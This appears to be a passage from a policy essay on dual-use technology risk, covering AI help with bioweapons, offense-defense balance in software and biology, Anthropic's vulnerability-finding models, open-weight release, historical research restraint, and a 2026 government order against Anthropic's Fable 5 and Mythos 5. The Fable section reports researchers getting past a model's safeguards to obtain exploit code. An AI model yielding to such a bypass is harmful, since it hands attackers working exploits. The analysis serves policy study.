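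The other cases were similarly ambiguous. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models had given limited help. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The last two cases involved toxins that might become medicines or weapons. The classifier let most of the work proceed because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

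These cases provide little evidence about disturbed loners. Everyone involved was a working scientist, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. AI mostly saved time for people who already had skills and laboratories. The report does suggest another way for motive and ability to combine, which Amodei's example of the loner and the virologist omits. In the Soviet biological weapons program, a few officials had the motive and thousands of scientists supplied the ability, most of them thinking they were doing basic or defensive research.

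David Stiefel's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) concludes that clear evidence now shows some people will try to misuse AI, and that the risks are still manageable. The first claim is well supported for cyberattacks, fraud and conventional weapons, which the report also covers. It goes too far for biology, because breaking a company's rules about who may use its models is different from planning to kill people. Stiefel is also encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted each case, but Anthropic can only report the cases it finds.

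A month later, Stephen Casper and three colleagues instead worked backward from an imagined attack. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), they ask how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Writing predictions down in advance is useful because people tend to see a disaster as confirming what they already believed. But the clearest test of these predictions would be an actual attack, and they don't establish how likely one is.

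### An estimate for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025), also a senior author on the Active Site trial, tries to estimate the risk that a person or very small group will start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He divides the world's potential attackers into biology PhDs with laboratory experience, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. For each group, he estimates how many could make a virus, how many could do so without being stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimates the chance that an attack would become an epidemic and how many people it would kill.

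His starting estimate is that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack. He puts the chance that one of them causes an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year, and his central estimate is that the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people.

Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly risk rises only about sevenfold, to 1 percent, because most of the newly capable people are in groups he considers much less likely than biology PhDs to try, even though he assumes AI would double the share of them who do. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year for 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 22 percent,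 compared with about 4 percent at the lower rate.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the model. Their central estimates were somewhat lower, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all filled in the same model. The estimates are also very uncertain, and Righetti's own 90 percent range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15 to about 13 percent.

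The number of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would do so each year. If 89,000 people had been capable for the past ten years and each had that annual chance of trying, there would be a 77 percent chance of no attempts. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance would be 97 percent. A decade without attempts is therefore likely at either rate. It is evidence against much higher rates, since at ten times Righetti's figure the chance of no attempts would be only 7 percent.

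The share of people who could succeed in a laboratory is much easier to study, and the Active Site trial provides a rough check on the AI scenario. AI did not raise the completion rate in that trial. But the confidence interval extends to a rate 2.62 times that of the group without AI, or about 17 percent, which is almost 11 percentage points higher. The trial therefore did not quite rule out the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario, even for the models of mid-2025. A larger trial with current models could narrow that range considerably, but it would not measure how many people want to use the ability to kill.

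## Whether defense can keep up with attack

Even if many people become able to attack, how much harm they do depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. The offense-defense balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that it is commonly measured by cost. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1, which favors defenders.

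Besides cost, speed matters, because a defense that arrives after the damage is no use. It also matters who has to succeed every time. A defender who stops 99 percent of attacks has a 63 percent chance of suffering at least one successful attack in 100 attempts. But if an attacker's plan has ten stages, and the police have a 10 percent chance of catching him at each, he gets through only about 35 percent of the time. Finally, defenders can repair some weaknesses, such as faulty code, but not others, such as the vulnerability of the human lung.

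*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of "offense-defense balance", such as how much damage attacks do. It argues that an overall verdict on which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for someone funding defenses, but someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous design still needs to know whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

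### Drexler's active shield

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that dangerous replicators could be too tough, small and fast-spreading to stop, "at least if we make no preparation" (quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*). To prepare, he proposed an active shield of defensive nanomachines that would patrol the environment, much as white blood cells patrol the body, and destroy every kind of hostile replicator.

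Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. He had similar objections to shields against engineered organisms and robots. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Clarke guessed that a total defense might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would also produce weapons far worse than missiles.

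Joy was right to worry, although "nothing could prevent" is too strong, because engineers might be able to limit what the defensive machines can do. Immune systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and countless animals died when they failed, but there is only one biosphere to test a shield on. The shield would also have to be everywhere and identify threats without human direction. Anyone who took control of it could misuse it as a weapon already in position.

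Others found active shields just as alarming but had trouble improving on them. In a proposal published by Nanotechnology Now (2004), a novelist called them "seemingly suicidal" but admitted that the alternative was insane in its own way.

Kurzweil had endorsed a ban on machines that can replicate in the wild, but he seems to have had doubts about its effect on defense. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a blog post about a dinner with him, he thought the move away from self-replicating assemblers was largely political and that people would still need them to defend against malicious ones. If he was right, the ban would give up more than Phoenix and Drexler supposed, since defenders might have to copy their machines as fast as attackers do.

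### The comparison with computer viruses

In his 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil found some reassurance in the history of computer viruses. Programmers developed what he called an immune system against them, and the viruses did not destroy computer networks as people had first feared. He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and communication links.

Kurzweil gave no calculation for his figure of a tenth of one percent, and it would look doubtful today if it covered all computer crime. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime might cost around $500 billion a year. For that to be a tenth of one percent of the benefit, the benefit would have to be $500 trillion a year, about four times world economic output. But he was writing only about self-replicating programs, which do a small part of this damage. His broader point, that computers are worth having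 despite the people who abuse them, is hard to dispute.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and replied that this strengthens his case. People release them more readily because they are rarely deadly, and defenders are relaxed about them for the same reason. He expected the response to something lethal to be "vastly more intense."

Covid-19 tested how much an intense effort can achieve. Governments spent enormous sums, and scientists had the virus's genome in January 2020 and designed the first vaccines within days. A Western regulator first authorized a vaccine that December, after about 1.5 million people had died by official counts. Most of the delay came from testing the vaccine on people and manufacturing it, and neither can be done as quickly as sending out a software update. A company can fix its own website within hours and restore a ruined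 computer from a backup.

### How the balance changes with investment

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, which a fixed ratio such as 3 to 1 leaves out. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly worthless because attackers can walk around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good.

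They found a similar pattern in a simple model of software, in which more effort on both sides first helps attackers and then helps defenders. Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them at random, and defenders find D. The attackers can then expect to have A × (N − D) / N flaws that the defenders have missed. In a program with 100 flaws, attackers can expect to have 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100.

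The model also explains why early defensive work can seem pointless. If a system has a million flaws and each side finds 100, the chance that both found even one of the same flaws is about 1 percent, so the defenders' repairs hardly affect the attackers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at a point must stop an attack there. Defenders must be able to protect every point if they invest enough. At lower levels of investment, attackers must be able to find gaps. An attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

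Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target, then on average 2 of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 of 100 get past 100. Doubling the number of both missiles and interceptors doubles the damage. The defender can't simply keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

### When publication helps defenders

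In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), Dafoe and Toby Shevlane, also at Oxford, compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publication does little additional harm if attackers would have found the information anyway or can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain if the information is new to them, an effective remedy exists, and they can get the remedy to everyone cheaply.

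Physical locks illustrate the last requirement. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. This would have been normal practice in software, but locksmiths called it irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, building by building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. Publishing designs for uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

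Shevlane and Dafoe conclude tentatively that openness is less protective in AI research than in computer security. Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and these are harder to change than code. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a publication that reduces security could still be worthwhile.

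### Software, biology and nanotechnology

Software is a favorable case for defense. A given version of a program has a finite number of flaws, each repair removes one completely, and developers can send repairs to millions of machines over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaws on their own, so keeping them secret achieves little. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that hiding how a well-protected system works can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy. But programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders win in the long run only if they find and repair flaws faster than programmers add them.

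Defense is much weaker in biology. Vaccination can protect nearly everyone against one known disease, as it did with smallpox, but an attacker can choose a different pathogen or alter one, and some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. Being ahead in technology may not help enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Publishing details of a dangerous virus therefore helps defenders mainly when they can use those details to develop a treatment in time. Clean air and good masks come closest to a complete defense, because they work against many airborne diseases and nobody has to know which one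 is coming.

In molecular nanotechnology, an active shield would try to protect every point on Earth. It might have the same problem as the interceptors, with the defensive machines harming one another or the life they are meant to protect. Nobody knows whether one defensive machine could reliably beat one hostile machine, because neither exists. If stopping a replicator requires a working shield, a warning like the one that reached the passengers of the fourth plane would not be enough, and publishing a replicator's design before the shield exists would mostly help attackers.

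### What Anthropic's Mythos models found

In 2026 AI companies tested the prediction about software on a very large scale. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On April 7 the company announced that it would not release the model generally and would let defenders use it first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

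One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary" (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

By May 22, when Anthropic published its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and repair flaws, and no longer by how quickly they could find them. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software had asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to design repairs. In June, Anthropic extended access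 to about 150 more organizations, as *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes.

Anthropic also keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the totals for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) lists those for November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
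| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still open tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The actual backlog is larger than these totals, because outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidate flaws by November.

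These figures probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. They include minor flaws, more than 3,000 reports that no outside firm had checked first, and recent reports that maintainers have had little time to deal with. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. But a patch protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet.

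Companies repairing their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. Money and staff seem to matter more here than access to the strongest model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that organizations that are behind in security benefit when Apple or Google improves a product, but that many also run software of their own that they have to pay to protect.

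Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us." He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. As evidence against that claim, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to resolve, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic has partly addressed it by publishing a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that the company didn't invent or change it.

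### Finding flaws without fixing them

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, which was a reasonable simplification when finding flaws was the hard part. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 80. If the defenders repair everything they find, the attackers have about 16 left. If the defenders repair only 12 percent of what they find, the attackers have about 72. Better tools for finding flaws can therefore keep helping attackers for much longer than the model suggests, unless repairs speed up too.

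In the model, however, defenders benefit if both sides use similar AI models. The two sides will then tend to find the same flaws, so each repair is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used.

Repairing software quickly has its own dangers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, later one of the Glasswing partners, sent out a faulty routine update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The company had sent it to customers all at once, and a gradual release would have revealed the problem. Anthropic now advises organizations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. This is probably right when attackers can exploit a flaw within days, but it means accepting more accidents of this kind.

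Defenders can also limit the damage after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyzes a game in which a defender divides a budget between finding flaws and responding to intrusions, and an attacker then decides how hard to try. When attacks cost very little, the best plan puts all of the extra money into responding faster. In one example, this cut the expected time a system spends under an attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the defender's total cost by more than a third. The numbers depend on the chosen settings, but putting extra money into faster response is sensible for anyone who can't repair flaws as fast as AI finds them.

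Early access gave defenders a real but limited advantage. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon. In October 2026 it moved the Glasswing partners into a wider program, with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

### Defenses against engineered disease

In biology, the defense closest to a software fix is screening DNA orders. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Before making a sequence, a company can compare it with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening costs little, barely affects legitimate researchers, and interrupts an attack early.

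Progress toward universal screening has been slow. Several large suppliers agreed to screen in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House adopted a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so 15 years after the first guidance the government was still deciding what to require. A partial rule also gives limited protection, because a buyer whom one company turns away can try another.

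Screening software can at least be repaired. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce variants that existing screening programs missed. The team privately warned the suppliers before publishing, as security researchers do, and the improved programs caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The repair took months of coordination, and some variants still got through.

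Defense is slower once a disease is spreading. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If an outbreak doubled every week and nothing slowed it, 1,000 infections would become about 20 million in that time. Even a vaccine that met this ambitious goal would arrive too late for many people, who would need masks, tests and better ventilation in the meantime. Governments have to stockpile or install most of these in advance, but they tend to lose interest between pandemics.

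### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Early access only works while the developer controls who can use the model. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day.

There are still good reasons to publish open-weight models. Small companies and independent researchers, including defenders whom a vetting program might turn away, can use them without permission, study how they work, and run them on private data. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue that openness has similar benefits in robotics and that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging. They also report that the Islamic State used open-source software with commercial drones, and that Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones with a flight program anyone can download. They recommend choosing among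 intermediate options, such as staged release and access for trusted researchers.

The main argument for releasing model weights is about marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, set out this argument and found that most studies of misuse had not made the comparison, so the evidence was too weak to say how large the marginal risk was. It is fair to ask for the comparison, because a model that repeats what is in every library does little additional harm.

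The US government used the same standard in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reviewed models with widely available weights at President Biden's request. In July the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. This was a reasonable conclusion about the models of that time, but they could not find thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, so the review is a poor guide to current models.

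Marginal risk also depends on what other people have already released. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 10 percent over what was available before. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high, although every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field." This is a good rule if the field can coordinate, but a single developer may achieve much less by holding back when others won't cooperate.

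The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lag closed ones by about three months on average. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Amodei's estimate that American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones suggests a somewhat longer gap. At the recent pace, clearing the Glasswing backlog would take nearly four years, far longer than either estimate of the gap.

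In 2000, Joy wrote of dangerous ideas, "Once they are out, they are out," and this applies even more literally to model weights. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds a new way people are misusing a closed model, it can tighten the safeguards for every user that day. Software patches work because nearly everyone who runs the software wants the repair. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but the people it is worried about will keep the old one.

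A developer can't take back a model it has published, so when a model has a new and dangerous capability, uncertainty is a reason to wait. How long to wait depends on the capability. If the model can find software flaws, the developer could wait until most of the important systems have been repaired, and could measure the progress. If the model can help with biological weapons, there is no comparable list of repairs, and the developer might have to wait until screening, ventilation and vaccine production are far better than they are now.

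## Whether restraint can hold, and what it costs

A developer who holds back a dangerous model gains little if someone else soon publishes an equally dangerous one. Nearly everyone who rejected Joy's proposal made some version of this objection. They argued that a ban would stop only the people who obeyed it, while others carried on in secret or in another country, and that the least responsible developers would eventually take the lead.

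For a ban to make people less safe by ending responsible developers' lead, some people must be willing to break it and able to do the work without help from those who obey it. A secret program that depends on published research, commercial equipment and university-trained staff slows down when open work stops. The violators must also be hard to catch. Finally, the responsible developers must have been planning to use their lead for something, such as building a defense, because otherwise losing it makes no one less safe.

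A ban on open research can slow down a secret weapons program that ignores the ban and still make things worse. Suppose the program would need six years to build a weapon if it could draw on open research, and twelve years without it. The ban would delay the weapon by six years. But if open researchers would have finished a defense in five years, the ban would leave people defenseless when the weapon arrived.

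### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that altered bacteria might spread resistance to antibiotics. At Asilomar the following February, about 140 scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned these rules into guidelines in 1976.

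No violation of the moratorium ever came to light, but a few researchers did violate the guidelines. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public learned of the violation months later from a news report in *Science*. A rival team from Harvard took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the guidelines required a level of containment that was hard to find in the United States. The work moved abroad, which is consistent with the objection, but the British laboratory was more secure than the one the team left.

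The restraint around Asilomar delayed experiments by perhaps a year or two, and most of them turned out to be safe. Restraint was easier because the field was small, most of its members depended on the same few funders, and they had to postpone the technology rather than give it up. Nobody involved wanted to hurt anyone, and the organizers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can hold back together to prevent accidents, but weak evidence about people who want to cause harm.

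### The ban on biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological ones were much use in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

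The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization set up in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The program employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments had little idea of the program's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

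The best evidence for the objection is that the Soviet Union cheated for almost two decades and took the lead in a technology that others had given up. But the Soviet program was older than the convention, and the United States would not have stopped it by keeping its own weapons. The convention also allowed research on vaccines and other defenses, so countries that complied did not have to leave themselves unprotected. As far as anyone knows, the Soviet weapons were never used in a war, so the lead turned out to be of little use.

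Inspections might have caught the cheating earlier. Negotiators spent six years drafting a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, less than two months before the September attacks. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. Joy had hoped that new protections for intellectual property would prevent such exposure.

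### From mousepox to the funding pause

Early in 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus more dangerous while trying to develop a contraceptive for wild mice. The altered virus killed mice that should have been resistant, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics asked whether the scientists should have published the work.

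In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published a report on dual-use research, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease spread. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, and the government created an advisory board to guide them.

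The board's hardest case came in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. It first asked the journals to leave out key details, but changed its mind after the papers were revised, and they were published in full in 2012. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that researchers voluntarily halted the work until January 2013. US officials published new rules the next month. The leading laboratories kept to the halt, but as at Asilomar, they did so mainly to allow time for rules that would let them continue.

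In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause affected about 20 projects, some of which soon received exemptions. Officials lifted it in December 2017 and promised special reviews of such research, but reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years.

The pause did not cover work without federal funding. In 2018 a privately funded Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, as a step toward a safer vaccine. The government also funded research that was hard to oversee from Washington. NIH helped fund work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus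 became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this, but in January 2025 the government barred it from federal funding for five years.

### The pathogen policy of 2026

The Biden administration issued broader rules in May 2024. UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* reports that the rules required special review for more studies but were narrower than many scientists had feared. The day before they were due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways, and called for a stricter policy.

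NIH then searched its grants for work that fit the new definition. It suspended more than 40 awards, and one of its officials flagged another 172 in a letter for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended awards related to tuberculosis. Many of these were for basic studies of the bacterium that causes the disease. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying this research could lead to more deaths, though nobody can say how many.

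The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed on July 20. It forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes are close to the Fink committee's list, but the committee wanted reviews rather than a ban. Research that only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days.

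Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared harmless each year. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the reviews are running and agencies have issued their own guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

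The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the line between the two categories ambiguous and warned that the ban would make the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy's wording supports the charge of ambiguity. Its opening section says that some research "should not be undertaken" under any circumstances, but a footnote says that possible medical benefits should be weighed against the harm. A cautious university will probably drop work near the line. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out to be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive," according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

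The policy also leaves gaps. It only encourages institutions without federal life-science funding to comply, and the US government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even if it uses AI to design new biological agents, though officials will monitor the field, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The ban on federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" keeps American money out of risky foreign projects, but it also ends whatever influence American funders had over how carefully those laboratories worked.

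In this field, restraint has mostly held among scientists who depend on the same funders, and least among those with other funding. There is no public evidence that restraint drove dangerous research into secrecy, but a secret program would leave none, as the Soviet case shows.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release.

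Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

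Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. The Commerce Department had used similar letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Officials said they had acted reluctantly. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one of them said the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. He wanted the models locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's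 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same article reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

Anthropic denied nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method was narrow and essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every such trick, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new frontier releases. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. The source also denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

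The public evidence favors Anthropic on how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also says government testers agreed that both the original and the revised safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." If the testers thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn that evening. But this is Anthropic's account. The government has not published its own assessment, and outsiders can't tell who is right about the phone calls.

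### How the dispute ended

On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations trusted as cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, while Fable stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing them.

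The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, although the order covered foreigners from every country. Users of a model served over the internet never receive its weights, and regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but thought Congress should write proper standards. A legal technology company sued on June 23.

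The order would also have been easy to evade. The R Street Institute pointed out that people can disguise their location, and that nothing stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. Anyone could also get similar help with the flaws described in Amazon's report from other models, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. The case fits the underground objection well in that the government restrained one developer with unusually strong safeguards and left its competitors alone.

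But the order also showed that restraint can take effect very quickly when a model runs only on its developer's computers. Within hours, the government withdrew a product used around the world. It could not have done this with an open-weight model or a virus.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Companies may therefore not regard the process as entirely voluntary.

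### Laws, bills and agreements

American state laws on AI mostly require developers to disclose their practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws could expose a careless company, and the fines may deter some carelessness, but they don't directly prevent anyone from obtaining a dangerous capability.

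Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published days before the Fable order, that transparency had been the right aim while the dangers were unclear but was no longer enough. He wanted mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Three major proposals in Congress would create such a power, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and another would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but none of the three has passed.

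There is much less restraint between countries. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out one terrible use of AI but does not limit what either country may develop, and neither can easily verify that the other is complying.

### Why AI is easier to restrain than nanotechnology, and harder

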